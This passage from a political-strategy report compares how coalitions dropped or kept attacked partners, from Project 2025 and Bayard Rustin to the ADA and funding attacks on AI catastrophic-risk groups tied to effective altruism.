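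The Intercept (2024) compared old versions of the project's website and found that seven groups had disappeared from the board. At least four disappeared before Donald Trump disowned the project in early July: FreedomWorks in February 2024, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in March, and the Discovery Institute in late June. This timing complicates the explanation that the groups left to escape bad publicity.

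The reasons for those four departures are unclear. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies said Heritage had listed it by mistake, though its name had been on the list for nearly a year. The Competitive Enterprise Institute gave no reason, and its staff had praised the project as recently as February. When it left, most voters had never heard of Project 2025. *Project 2025* (2024), a poll by the Democratic-aligned group Navigator Research, found that even in late June only 23% had heard "a lot" or "some" about it.

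Pressure better explains the next exit. Within days of Trump's statement, America First Legal, run by the former Trump adviser Stephen Miller, asked Heritage to remove its name from the project's advisory board. America First Legal's general counsel had written the plan's chapter on the Justice Department, and Miller had appeared in one of the project's training videos. Miller told Steakin that he had "zero involvement" (*Pro-Trump group asks to be removed from Project 2025 advisory board*, 2024).

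Two more groups left the following week. Americans United for Life, an anti-abortion organization, said it wanted to remain nonpartisan during the election and would continue to work with Heritage when it could. The Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank, said it had contributed ideas only on labor and energy and did not endorse everything in the plan. Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that some people stayed in the project but avoided interviews and public appearances.

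Mackinac's explanation is the best argument for leaving. A group that writes two pages about energy should not have to defend proposals to outlaw pornography, and readers will assume that an advisory board supports the plan it advises on. It is less clear why the center discovered the problem five months after joining, since the whole book was already public by then.

The departures did not visibly slow the attacks. Democrats mocked a giant copy of the book at their August convention, and allied groups built websites linking House Republicans to the plan, according to ABC News' *How Project 2025's rightward vision became a flashpoint in this year's election*. In Navigator Research's polls, the project's net favorability fell from −9 points in late June to −32 in mid-July and −41 in mid-September. In an NBC News poll that September, 57% of voters viewed it negatively and 4% positively.

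Trump's denials had a limited effect on voters' beliefs. In mid-July, those who thought the plan accurately described what he stood for outnumbered those who did not by 29 points. The gap rose to 35 points in early August and fell to 25 by mid-September, with larger drops among independents and Republicans. Trump may have persuaded some of his own side, but most people with an opinion still connected him with the plan.

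Tevi Troy, a historian and former aide to George W. Bush, says in Michigan Public's *Trump has rolled out many of the Project 2025 policies* (2026) that Trump made Project 2025 "more radioactive" by disavowing it, and that he could have called it ordinary think-tank work to consider after the election. Trump's advisers could answer that he won, but neither the victory nor the polls show how he would have done with Troy's approach.

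The break was also brief. After the election, Trump appointed Russell Vought, one of the plan's architects, as his budget director, and Miller returned to the White House. In June 2026, Heritage said that the administration had put 53% of the plan's proposals into effect, according to Bloomberg's *Over Half of Project 2025 Now in Place, Heritage Foundation Says* (2026). A progressive group's count of 283 actions out of 532 gives the same percentage. The allies had hidden their alliance during the campaign and lost little by it. Paul Dans, the project's director, lost the most, leaving Heritage in the summer of 2024. Heritage denied that the Trump campaign had forced him out, but a former aide said in Swenson and Mascaro's *Heritage Foundation’s Project 2025 director steps down after blowback from Trump camp* (2024) that it almost certainly had.

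### Comparing the outcomes

| Case | What the allies did | What opponents did next | Main gain | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIO, 1949–50 | Expelled eleven unions | Continued to seek limits on unions | Unity behind Truman and the Democrats | About a million members |
| SANE, 1960 | Dismissed an organizer, barred Communists and closed the New York groups | Renewed the charge in March 1961 | Possibly easier access to President Kennedy | Pauling, Gilmore and many New York activists |
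| ENDA, 2007 | Removed gender identity from the bill | Tried to block the narrower bill | A House majority of 51 | Unity among LGBT groups, with no law in return |
| ACORN, 2009 | Cut off money and partnerships | Investigated SEIU and other allies | Distance from a badly managed group | A national organization with 500,000 members |
| Project 2025, 2024 | Left the advisory board or disowned the plan | Continued until the election | Possibly some votes for Trump | Little, because the alliance soon resumed |

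The attacks continued in all five cases after the coalition dropped its partner, most likely because the opponents had other goals. Employers wanted weaker unions, Republicans wanted to defeat ENDA, and Democrats wanted to defeat Trump. Attacking the partner helped them pursue those goals, which did not change when the partner was gone.

Dropping a partner may have helped even when the attacks continued, because they might have done more harm if the partner had stayed. If the CIO had kept its left-led unions in 1949, Truman might have abandoned it, and Congress might have passed harsher laws. The five cases may also be unrepresentative. All are American, two involve the fear of Communism during the early Cold War, and a random sample of broken alliances might include many in which dropping the partner worked and drew little attention. A fair comparison would also need coalitions that kept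 a partner under attack, as the organizers of the 1963 March on Washington did with Bayard Rustin and disability groups did with people who had HIV during the campaign for the Americans with Disabilities Act.

Even so, the losses fit the rule for staying or leaving. They were greatest where the partner did work that nobody else was ready to take over, as the left-led unions and ACORN did. The Mackinac Center gave up almost nothing by removing its name from a list. A coalition can estimate this loss before it acts, because it knows what its partner does even when it cannot predict what its opponents will do.

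Some of the decisions were also easier to reverse than others. ENDA's sponsors restored gender identity to the bill two years later, and Trump hired the people he had disowned. ACORN's former supporters could not reverse theirs, because the group no longer existed when the auditors reported. But Harshbarger published his findings three months after the first video, so a donor who had suspended payments in September instead of ending them could have read his report before deciding, and made further money conditional on the management reforms he recommended.

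## How have coalitions kept an exposed member?

Some coalitions have kept a member under attack and still won. The leaders of the 1963 March on Washington defended their chief organizer, Bayard Rustin, when a senator publicized his police record. In 1990, disability groups rejected a version of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) that would have let employers move workers with HIV out of jobs handling food. Both campaigns are famous partly because they succeeded, so they don't show how often coalitions succeed when they keep an attacked member. Rustin's case can also be compared with what happened three years earlier, when Martin Luther King Jr. let him go.

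### Rustin resigns, 1960

Rustin was a Quaker pacifist and an exceptional organizer, but his opponents could attack him on several grounds. He had belonged to the Young Communist League in the 1930s, had gone to prison as a conscientious objector during the Second World War, and was gay. In 1953, police in Pasadena, California, arrested him with two other men, and a judge sentenced him to 60 days in jail on a morals charge. His employer, the pacifist Fellowship of Reconciliation, then asked him to resign, according to the King Institute's *Rustin, Bayard*.

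Rustin began advising King in 1956, during the bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama. He helped create King's organization, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), and drafted much of King's memoir, but would not let King credit him in the book.

In June 1960, King and the union leader A. Philip Randolph were planning protests at both parties' conventions. Adam Clayton Powell Jr., a Black congressman from Harlem, told a Baptist audience that the two men were "captives" of hidden interests and that Rustin had undue influence over King. Powell may have worried that the protests would cost him the chair of a House committee. Rustin later recalled a private threat that Powell would allege a sexual relationship between Rustin and King if the protest at the Democratic convention went ahead. Rustin said there was no such relationship.

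In a telegram of 24 June, King (1960, *To Adam Clayton Powell, Jr*) asked Powell to correct his "false charges" in public but promised not to answer them in the press. King also reminded Powell that he had recommended Rustin. Three days later, Rustin resigned from the SCLC.

Rustin formally resigned. In a recollection published by The Advocate (2015), he said he had felt obliged to relieve King of some of the harassment he faced. But King did not publicly ask him to stay, and the writer James Baldwin regarded the resignation as forced. Baldwin wrote in *Harper's Magazine* that King had lost "moral credit" by giving in to Powell. In *From Bayard Rustin* (1961), Rustin told King that he had written to the magazine to object. King replied that he had thought about answering, but that a response would be "better coming from you".

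The protests went ahead despite the resignation. Rustin said in a 1969 oral history for the LBJ Library that they took place at both conventions, even though Powell opposed them. Powell had separated King from Rustin without getting what he reportedly demanded. King consulted Rustin about the conventions that summer, but the two then had little contact until early 1963.

### The March on Washington keeps him, 1963

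On 2 July 1963, the heads of six civil rights organizations met in New York to plan the march. John Lewis, who led the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, said in an interview for the University of Virginia that Roy Wilkins of the NAACP and Whitney Young of the National Urban League objected to putting Rustin in charge. Younge's *Bayard Rustin* quotes Wilkins as saying he personally did not care what people said about Rustin, but did not want to have to defend Rustin's draft record, sex life and Communist past in public.

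King, Lewis and James Farmer of the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) discussed the objection separately and got around it by proposing Randolph as head of the march, knowing that he would choose Rustin as his deputy. Wilkins told Randolph not to expect any help from him "when the trouble starts". The objectors had already predicted that southern senators would denounce Rustin on the Senate floor.

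On 2 August, Rustin told the Associated Press about his conviction and said he would let the movement's leaders decide whether it would affect the cause. According to a press report reprinted in the Congressional Record (1963), the Nashville Banner had requested the interview, so it was not entirely his own idea, although the Rustin Center's *‘Mr. March’ Emphasizes Peaceful Demonstration* (2025) presents it as a proactive move. A week earlier, the Banner had published claims about Rustin's Communist ties from the files of Senator Strom Thurmond, a segregationist from South Carolina.

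When reporters asked Randolph the next day whether Rustin would resign, Randolph said no and called him "Mr. March-on-Washington himself". King praised Rustin in the Washington Post on 11 August. On 12 August, Randolph issued a statement of "complete confidence" in Rustin, according to the Rustin Center.

Thurmond gave his speech on 13 August, fifteen days before the march. He put Rustin's arrest record and a jail booking slip into the Congressional Record. He also suggested that Randolph could perhaps condone Rustin's past, since Randolph's name appeared on the letterhead of the Highlander Center in Tennessee. Thurmond said the center's founder had run a school that the state closed on grounds of immorality.

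The leaders kept Rustin. He answered the charges himself the next day in a three-page *Statement regarding Communist charges* (Rustin, 1963). Younge writes that Wilkins ended up defending him too. More than 200,000 people came to Washington on 28 August.

### Why the second attack failed

Powell's attack threatened King directly, because the story was about him and he could hardly deny it without spreading it. Thurmond's attack was mostly about Rustin, and the worst of it had already been in the newspapers for eleven days.

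Powell and Thurmond also had different relationships with the movement. King had publicly supported Powell's re-election, and a feud between them would have divided Black voters and churches. Nobody in the movement needed Thurmond's approval. The activist Eleanor Holmes told Younge that there were probably some homophobes in the movement, "but you knew how to behave when Strom Thurmond attacked". Thurmond's attack made it more damaging to be seen deserting Rustin.

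Rustin was also harder to replace in 1963. He had eight weeks to organize the march, and by mid-August only two were left. Lewis did not think anyone else could have done the job.

Finally, the leaders had already argued about Rustin before Thurmond spoke in 1963. Randolph had accepted responsibility for him, and Wilkins had stated his objections in private. In 1960, King had only days to decide whether to keep Rustin, and he was about to leave for Brazil.

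Younge attributes the failure of Thurmond's attack to its timing and its source. That is plausible, but so much changed between 1960 and 1963 that we can't tell from two episodes what mattered most. I'd be wary of crediting the leaders' principles alone, since the same movement turned away less valuable people for the same reasons. Farmer told Younge that he screened out Communists, homosexuals and drug addicts when he chose volunteers for the Freedom Rides, the 1961 bus journeys that challenged segregation.

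### The Chapman amendment, 1990

The ADA, a bill to ban discrimination against disabled people at work and in public places, covered people with HIV. In May 1990, the House of Representatives voted 199 to 187 for an amendment by Representative Jim Chapman. It allowed employers to move workers with transmittable diseases such as AIDS out of food handling without cutting their pay (Los Angeles Times, *THE HOUSE*). The House then passed the whole bill 403 to 20 (Los Angeles Times, *Job Rights Voted for Disabled*).

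The amendment would have done little for public health. The bill already let employers remove anyone who posed a direct threat to other people's safety. According to a paper against the amendment in the Dole Archives, even the amendment's supporters, including the National Restaurant Association, admitted there was no scientific evidence that food handling could spread AIDS. Senator Jesse Helms argued instead that customers' fears could destroy a restaurant, "rightly or wrongly".

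The Senate had passed its own version without the amendment, but most senators seemed to favor the amendment. When Helms moved to instruct the Senate's negotiators to accept it, only 40 senators voted to set his motion aside. Corada's *Enshrining the ADA* describes the vote. It is a copy of a chapter from Young's *Equality of Opportunity* (1997), a history of the Act for the National Council on Disability.

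The disability groups had promised each other more than a year earlier that they would stand together. They could compromise on timing but not on principles. Some advocates now wanted to accept the amendment to save the rest of the bill. Most refused, and the coalition announced it would withdraw its support for the ADA if the amendment stayed in.

They repeated the threat at the White House. Boyden Gray, President Bush's counsel, told them that they had most of what they wanted and that compromise was normal. Pat Wright, a leading disability lobbyist, answered that the coalition would oppose the bill. The others at the table then spoke against the amendment one by one. Bob Williams, who had cerebral palsy, recalled restaurants turning him away as a child because his presence bothered other customers. Tim McFeely of the Human Rights Campaign Fund was the only person there who represented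 people with AIDS. His organization, later renamed the Human Rights Campaign, supported the narrower ENDA in 2007.

It was a risky decision for a group whose own members did not have HIV. Let B be what the ADA is worth to such a group with the amendment in it, e the extra value of keeping the amendment out, and r the chance that the bill survives a refusal. If a failed bill is worth nothing, the group should refuse when

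r × (B + e) > B

Suppose B is 100. If e is 5, refusing makes sense when r is above 100 ÷ 105, or about 95%. If the group also values its allies' trust and fears that Congress will exclude the group's own members next, e might be 25, and r only has to be above 80%. r can be lower still if a failed bill can return the following year, so the promise to be flexible about timing made the promise about principles easier to keep.

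The real chance of success was probably well below 95%. The House negotiators rejected the amendment by only 12 votes to 10, although some who voted against it sympathized with it and wanted to save the bill. Giving in would have served the narrow self-interest of many of the disability groups. The threat was never tested because the amendment failed, but perhaps some of the groups would have given in if the vote had gone the other way.

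The coalition also needed a compromise at the end. Senator Orrin Hatch, a conservative Republican who had argued for the amendment, changed his mind after talking to Robert Silverstein, a Senate aide he had long worked with on disability policy. Silverstein warned him that a separate standard for one group would divide the people they had tried to unite. With help from Wright and others, Hatch wrote an alternative under which the health secretary would publish an annual list of diseases known to spread through food, and restaurants could move only workers who had one of them. Federal health officials had said that AIDS did not spread this way, so the compromise gave worried legislators something to vote for without excluding anyone for having HIV. Congress passed the final bill in July, and Bush signed it on the 26th.

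### The people whom the Act left out

The same coalition accepted other exclusions. In 1985 and 1986, federal judges allowed two employment cases to proceed on the theory that an older disability law could cover what the courts called transsexuals and transvestites. Colker (2004), in *The ADA's Journey Through Congress*, describes how Helms responded in 1988 with a housing bill amendment that denied transvestites protection as disabled people. The Senate passed it 89 to 2, and he later offered the same language for the ADA. Colker writes that Congress refused to compromise on HIV but "caved quickly" and excluded sexual minorities. The final Act also excludes compulsive gambling, kleptomania, pyromania and the current illegal use of drugs.

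The exclusion of transgender people would have been harder to fight than the Chapman amendment, because almost nobody in the Senate opposed the exclusion. Yet the argument against it was much the same, since Helms was again asking Congress to write a popular prejudice into law. The disability groups applied their promise of "one for all" to people they counted as their own.

Groups that represent marginalized people seldom promote the interests of their most disadvantaged members. Dwidar's *Power to the Partner* explains why, drawing on the political scientist Dara Strolovitch's research on single organizations. These groups' donors and dues-paying members tend to be better off, and they regard work for the most disadvantaged as "narrow" and "controversial". A coalition can therefore keep every member organization and still drop the people whom no member wants to defend.

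Dwidar argues that coalitions can also give an organization "cover" to support a neglected group. As one partner among many, it spends little of its own money on that support and can assure its donors that its main work has not suffered.

### What a varied coalition is worth

Dwidar also has evidence on whether an unusual partner is worth keeping. She studied comments that about 2,000 coalitions signed on proposed federal regulations between 2000 and 2016, using plagiarism-detection software to measure how much of each comment's language appeared in the final rule. Social and economic justice groups had more influence when they worked together. Coalitions that mixed different kinds of organizations, constituents or resources had more influence than uniform ones, but the benefit came mainly from having some diversity rather than adding more.

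If that holds for other kinds of lobbying, losing its only conservative group should hurt a liberal coalition more than losing one of five conservative groups. But a comment may resemble a rule because the agency already agreed with it, and influencing a regulation is not the same as winning a vote in Congress.

Differences between partners also make coalitions harder to hold together, so the partner that adds the most may be the hardest to keep. Dwidar, citing research by Suzanne Staggenborg and by Margaret Levi and Gillian Murphy, writes that coalitions are most likely to break when partners' ideologies, priorities and lobbying styles conflict.

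### A promise not to negotiate alone

The disability groups' promise worked because they made it before anyone offered them a deal. In the staffing campaign, the overtime deal was worth 17 to the nurses' union and staying in the coalition was worth 15. If a public promise raised the penalty for deserting from 3 to 6, the deal would be worth only 14 and the union would refuse it.

A promise to keep an exposed member has to bind the group whose support legislators most need. United ENDA's position did not bind the largest LGBT organization, which backed the narrower bill in 2007.

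Agreeing on what the promise covers also helps. ORS Impact's *Coalition Conditions for Success* (2025), a review of research for a foundation, describes how the Global Health Technologies Coalition slowed as it grew and its members' priorities diverged. Participants recommended settling basic principles early and using a membership application to check that newcomers share them. With such a check, the patients' charity might have learned about the billionaire before it put its name next to Open Wards'.

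A coalition that makes this promise nearly gives its most vulnerable member a veto. If the nurses refuse the overtime limit and the staffing law then fails, they will get neither, and the union's leaders will have to explain to members why they turned down shorter shifts. A promise with no exceptions would also force the coalition to defend a member who had done something inexcusable.

### A trusted defender

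A. Philip Randolph could defend Bayard Rustin better than Rustin could defend himself, because Randolph was the senior figure among the civil rights leaders. John Lewis remembered that it was very hard to say no to him. When James Baldwin criticized Rustin's 1960 resignation, Rustin had to answer the criticism himself, while Martin Luther King Jr. stayed out of the argument.

The opponents of the Chapman amendment also relied on people outside the group under attack. Religious organizations sent lawmakers a petition against it, according to the Dole Archives' *Correspondence from Faith leaders to Lawmakers about ADA opposing Chapman Amendment* (1990). The health secretary and the head of the Centers for Disease Control supplied letters on the science. Legislators who would have dismissed an AIDS organization as self-interested could not easily dismiss these outsiders for the same reason.

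No experiment isolates the effect of these defenders, and Congress might have dropped the amendment without the petition. Using well-respected defenders is consistent with McDonnell and Werner's finding that boycotts did not significantly increase refunds of political contributions from widely admired companies. But that finding concerns a company's own reputation, which may not protect an ally. Thurmond responded to Randolph's loyalty by attacking Randolph, and the attack might have hurt a less respected man.

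A defender also has to know the facts. If the nurses' union vouches for Open Wards and reporters then find a second undisclosed donor, the union will look dishonest or foolish, and it can hardly vouch for anyone again that year.

### A less visible role

Because Rustin's title was deputy director, Wilkins could accept a decision he disliked, and Randolph could be the public head of the march instead of Rustin. The coalition kept almost all of Rustin's work while making him somewhat less prominent.

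Reporters knew that Rustin ran the march, and Randolph said so. King's memoir came closer to hiding Rustin's involvement, since readers couldn't know that he had helped write it. Rustin said he did not want King to "bear this kind of burden". But when an ally keeps a relationship quiet, anyone who knows about it can threaten to reveal it.

Suppose the staffing campaign could disclose its link to the billionaire now, which would do it 8 units of harm, or hide the link. If reporters discover the link later, the harm is 20 units, because they will also write about the cover-up. With a chance h of discovery, hiding the link does 20 × h units of harm on average, which is less than 8 only if h is below 0.4. Private foundations in the United States have to list their grants in public tax filings, so h is probably much higher for money that passes through one.

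A smaller role is also unfair to the person who accepts it. Rustin had organized national marches and was doing the main work on the largest one yet, but men with less experience decided how much credit he could have. Some exposed members will leave rather than accept such terms, especially if they suspect they will be asked to resign next.

### Early disclosure of funding

Neither Rustin nor the disability groups were attacked over money, so their cases are only indirect evidence about disclosing funders. Because of Rustin's interview, Thurmond's revelations were no longer news. Rustin also left the decision to the march's leaders, who could not complain later that he had deceived them. But his conviction was ten years old, and at least some of the leaders knew about his past before he spoke to the press. Disclosure may have helped because the leaders had already decided to keep him.

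Open Wards could do something similar by telling its allies who funds it, how much each donor gives and what control each has, preferably before it joins the coalition. The allies could then ask questions in private and prepare a common answer. If the patients' charity could not accept the donor, it could leave before opponents could claim its departure as a victory. The ORS Impact review also recommends choosing funding that fits a coalition's mission, because money can change the coalition's priorities or make its members compete.

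Disclosure gives opponents material to use against the group. An arrest in 1953 was in the past by 1963, but when a grant is current, opponents can ask why the group doesn't return the money. Some donors will also stop giving if they cannot remain anonymous. Disclosure is therefore most useful to a group that can defend its funding, and it cannot help Open Wards much if the billionaire really does edit its reports.

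### Separate organizations with one demand

Allies can also limit their commitment to an exposed member. Levi and Murphy, who studied the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle, distinguish event coalitions, which form for a particular protest or campaign, from enduring ones, which cooperate over a longer period. The coalition behind the March on Washington was an event coalition, so Wilkins had to tolerate Rustin for only eight weeks, and the NAACP did not have to hire him.

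Joint statements such as the Pro-Human AI Declaration require even less commitment, because each signatory endorses only the text and can disagree with the others about everything else. ORS Impact describes an intermediate "opt-in" model, in which a central body plans the work and members join only the parts they support. The doctors' association could join Open Wards in signing a letter on nurse numbers and take no part in its protests.

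Loose arrangements are easy to join and leave. Their members usually share no staff and have little reason to make sacrifices for a partner. The disability groups could threaten to withdraw their support because they had agreed on far more than the wording of one letter. Legal separation also doesn't deter an opponent who is looking for connections, and a shared letterhead was enough for Thurmond to use against Randolph.

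### People who belong to several groups

Van Dyke and Amos include social ties among the main factors that help coalitions form. Shaffer (2000), in *Coalition work among environmental groups*, surveyed leaders of environmental groups and found that coalition work was more common in groups whose professional leaders had ties to other movement organizations. Shaffer studied whether groups take part in coalitions, not whether they stay in them under attack, but the same ties may matter for both.

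Rustin had many such ties. He had worked for Randolph on an earlier march plan in 1941, helped to found CORE, which Farmer led in 1963, and helped King create the SCLC. Three of the six leaders who discussed him on 2 July therefore had long experience of his work, which they could compare with what Thurmond later said.

Knowing someone does not guarantee their loyalty. Powell recommended Rustin to King and later used Rustin against King. Personal ties also give opponents more connections to publicize. In Hollywood, people who had worked with a blacklisted colleague found it harder to get jobs. If the director of Open Wards also sits on the board of the patients' charity, she can explain each organization to the other, but she also gives the hospital owners a reason to call the charity part of the billionaire's network.

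### Written rules of conduct

Rules of conduct let a coalition take responsibility for what its members do without having to defend everything about their beliefs or pasts. In a statement that Senator Hubert Humphrey put in the Senate record, the leaders of the march said it would be "orderly, but not subservient" (U.S. Senate, 1963). In another appeal, ten leaders asked marchers not to let "a few irresponsible people" create a new problem for the movement (U.S. Senate, 1963). The organizers also trained 2,000 marshals. Critics could still object to Rustin's past, but they could not reasonably claim that the march had no standards.

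A coalition also needs to decide who will apply its rules. For running coalitions in general, ORS Impact's review recommends bylaws, a procedure for resolving conflicts, and a steering committee that can act without everyone's consent. The research behind these recommendations does not test whether they help a coalition keep a member under attack. These measures would at least let Open Wards answer a charge before the doctors and nurses voted on it, and let the coalition suspend a member while it checked the facts.

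A rule's effect on an exposed member depends largely on what it forbids. A ban on violence applies equally to every member. SANE's ban on Communists, which its leaders adopted under attack, excluded people for their politics. If the march's leaders had banned people with criminal records, they would have excluded Rustin and many people whom southern police had arrested at sit-ins.

Even fair rules can leave a coalition with less energy. Rustin gave up one militant element of the march after another to bring in more churches and unions, and his young staff complained that he was turning it into a circus. He told them the march would succeed if at least 100,000 people came.

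## What attacks have catastrophic-risk groups drawn?

Opponents have mostly attacked catastrophic-risk groups over their donors, much as the hospital owners attack Open Wards. By 2023, reporters had traced a good deal of the money. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that year that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

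The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. Each of Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three main lieutenants on AI legislation had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy also gave the RAND Corporation, a think tank, $15.5 million in April and May 2023. It had already given $97 million in two grants to a Georgetown University center whose experts testified to Congress about AI.

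Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, expected the focus on extinction to distract lawmakers from harms that AI was already causing, such as bias and loss of privacy. She also feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would push for a licensing system that only a few large companies could cope with. Two of those companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had ties to Open Philanthropy. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, was married to Open Philanthropy's former chief executive.

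Open Philanthropy's spokesperson answered that rules for the most advanced systems would burden the richest companies most, and Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy. Horizon's director said Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had mentioned candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but had also said the program did not expect any particular worldview.

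Much of this was fair scrutiny, because the reporting named recipients, dates and amounts. The suggestion that the funder stood to profit was weaker, since the OpenAI grant bought no shares. Other organizations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, pay for congressional fellows. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from, which is reasonable to ask of any funder.

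### The Trump administration's campaign

The same ties became a national political issue in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for companies to "pace" AI development, and technology stocks fell. On 14 September, President Trump called the danger from AI a hoax. The Defense Department then posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Emil Michael, a Defense Department under secretary, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology.

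More posts followed, including one on 16 September that promised the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country" (quoted in Mathur 2026, *P(doom)*). Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, describes these posts as a campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

The next week, a memo attacking EA circulated in the White House. Its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work there, according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). The adviser wrote that EA had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The adviser also listed Amodei among the people who built the EA network and called his family's connections to it "The Anthropic knot". The memo also covered abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds", without directly linking Amodei to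 any of them.

Some of the evidence for this charge is sound. Many effective altruists think that a stranger's life abroad matters as much as a neighbor's, which is why the movement raised money for malaria prevention. Critics can also easily present its members as an elite. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 70% leaned left, 75% were white, 69% were male and the average age was 32. Effective altruist donors have also spent heavily on AI safety for years.

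EA money may have helped spread the idea of AI catastrophe, but that does not show that EA is behind the demand for regulation. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also called for slower development after AI agents hacked outside companies, and EA money cannot explain every warning. The source of a warning does not determine whether it is correct. "Foreign" is a particularly poor description because, although two Oxford philosophers started the movement, the donor and the companies at the center of the dispute are American.

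### Industry's allies and the charge of false grassroots support

Some of the administration's arguments came from people with money in AI. On 14 September, Shyam Sankar, an executive at the defense software company Palantir, published *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026). He wrote that EA's "ideas and money course through institutions" that build and govern AI, and compared its adherents to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, had for years been attacking what he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex."

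Hostility has also come from a Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company and who told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and dangerous. Like Sankar, the donor had a financial interest in the argument, though that does not make either of them wrong.

A related charge is that donors pay for movements that only look popular. PauseAI, an activist group that wants to halt development of the most advanced AI, is an obvious target. It has local chapters and calls itself a movement, but according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), its largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk. Critics have also questioned the origins of another campaign group, Humans First.

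To show that a group's supporters are fake, a critic would need evidence that the members were paid actors or that the funder dictated their positions, as British American Tobacco did when it secretly wrote other people's reports. A large grant is not enough. Nearly half of Americans favored a pause in a September 2026 poll, so donors did not invent that opinion. It is more plausible to charge that the organizations lobbying for a pause depend on a few rich donors, even if many people agree with them.

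The industry's political committees, such as Leading the Future, also depend on rich donors. Critics who object to Moskovitz's influence on AI policy should object to those donors' influence too, although super PACs do not usually claim to be grassroots movements.

### Criticism from the left

Critics on the left have said for longer that EA diverts attention from the people AI is already hurting. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argued that the movement was driving a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. She and the philosopher Émile Torres later grouped EA with several other Silicon Valley philosophies under the acronym TESCREAL.

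The evidence for the distraction argument is mostly about money. AlgorithmWatch, a European research and advocacy organization, points to $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to safety research focused on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. That figure shows what the donor considered important, but not that research on bias or surveillance lost funding, because the donor might otherwise have spent the money on malaria.

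Congress's attention is a better example of something one cause can take from another. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden White House's blueprint for an AI bill of rights, told Politico in 2023 that lawmakers might consider AI once and then move on. A RAND spokesperson replied that analysts could discuss catastrophic risks and other effects at the same time. Both could be right, because analysts can spend more time on AI than senators can.

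The other main charge from the left is that EA serves technology companies and their owners. It became much more common after the administration's campaign began:

- Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, urged her colleagues in tech policy to confront an "AI cult" among billionaires, whose roots she traced partly to EA.
- Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, warned that Anthropic's sale of shares to the public would bring billions of dollars to the movement.
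- Futrelle (2026), in *What’s the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, mocked Trump's conspiracy theories in The Nation but thought EA had worse faults than its fear of AI.
- Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued that Silicon Valley's elite embraced EA because it justified their wealth and power.
- Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) made the case that EA's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists.

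Torres's point about Anthropic is the most important of these attacks for a coalition because it concerns future funding. People who own Anthropic shares will have more to give to AI advocacy if the company does well, and their grantees may hesitate to demand rules that would hurt it. Torres exaggerates in calling Anthropic "basically an EA organization", but the conflict of interest exists even if that description is wrong.

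The left accuses EA of helping AI companies, while the Trump administration accuses it of holding them back. The accusations overlap on one point, since Sacks believes Anthropic wants regulation that would handicap its competitors, which is close to what Raji said about licensing. In principle, a rule could slow the industry and still protect its leading companies, so evidence for one accusation is not necessarily evidence against the other.

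### Criticism from within

People who also fear an AI catastrophe have begun to make a similar complaint. On 19 November, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement was too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let machines inherit the future. He wanted "humanists" to lead instead. The article appeared in AI Frontiers, a publication about the effects of AI. Also in AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create a universe of blissful AIs. His center had itself received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy.

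Such criticism may be harder to dismiss than Trump's because it comes from people who want stronger action on AI. The links it relies on are also well documented, but that doesn't show that they have weakened any group's demands. The best evidence would be a group that softened its position after receiving money from someone with Anthropic shares. PauseAI's history suggests that such links don't always have this effect, since the Future of Life Institute funds it and it still wants the companies to stop.

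If catastrophic-risk groups act on this argument, they may drop EA before labor or child-safety groups have to decide anything. That would count as shedding a partner only if the attacks caused the split. Williams's stated reason is a disagreement about who should control the future, which would be an ordinary reason for allies to split.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Violence gave opponents a different way to discredit these groups. On 10 April 2026, someone threw an incendiary device at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, of throwing it and then trying to smash the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. Nobody was hurt.

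Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* reports that the FBI's complaint against the accused attacker alleges he was carrying a document about AI's danger to humanity, in which he wrote about killing Altman and listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. His public defender told the court that he had been in a mental health crisis and that the case was "a property crime, at best".

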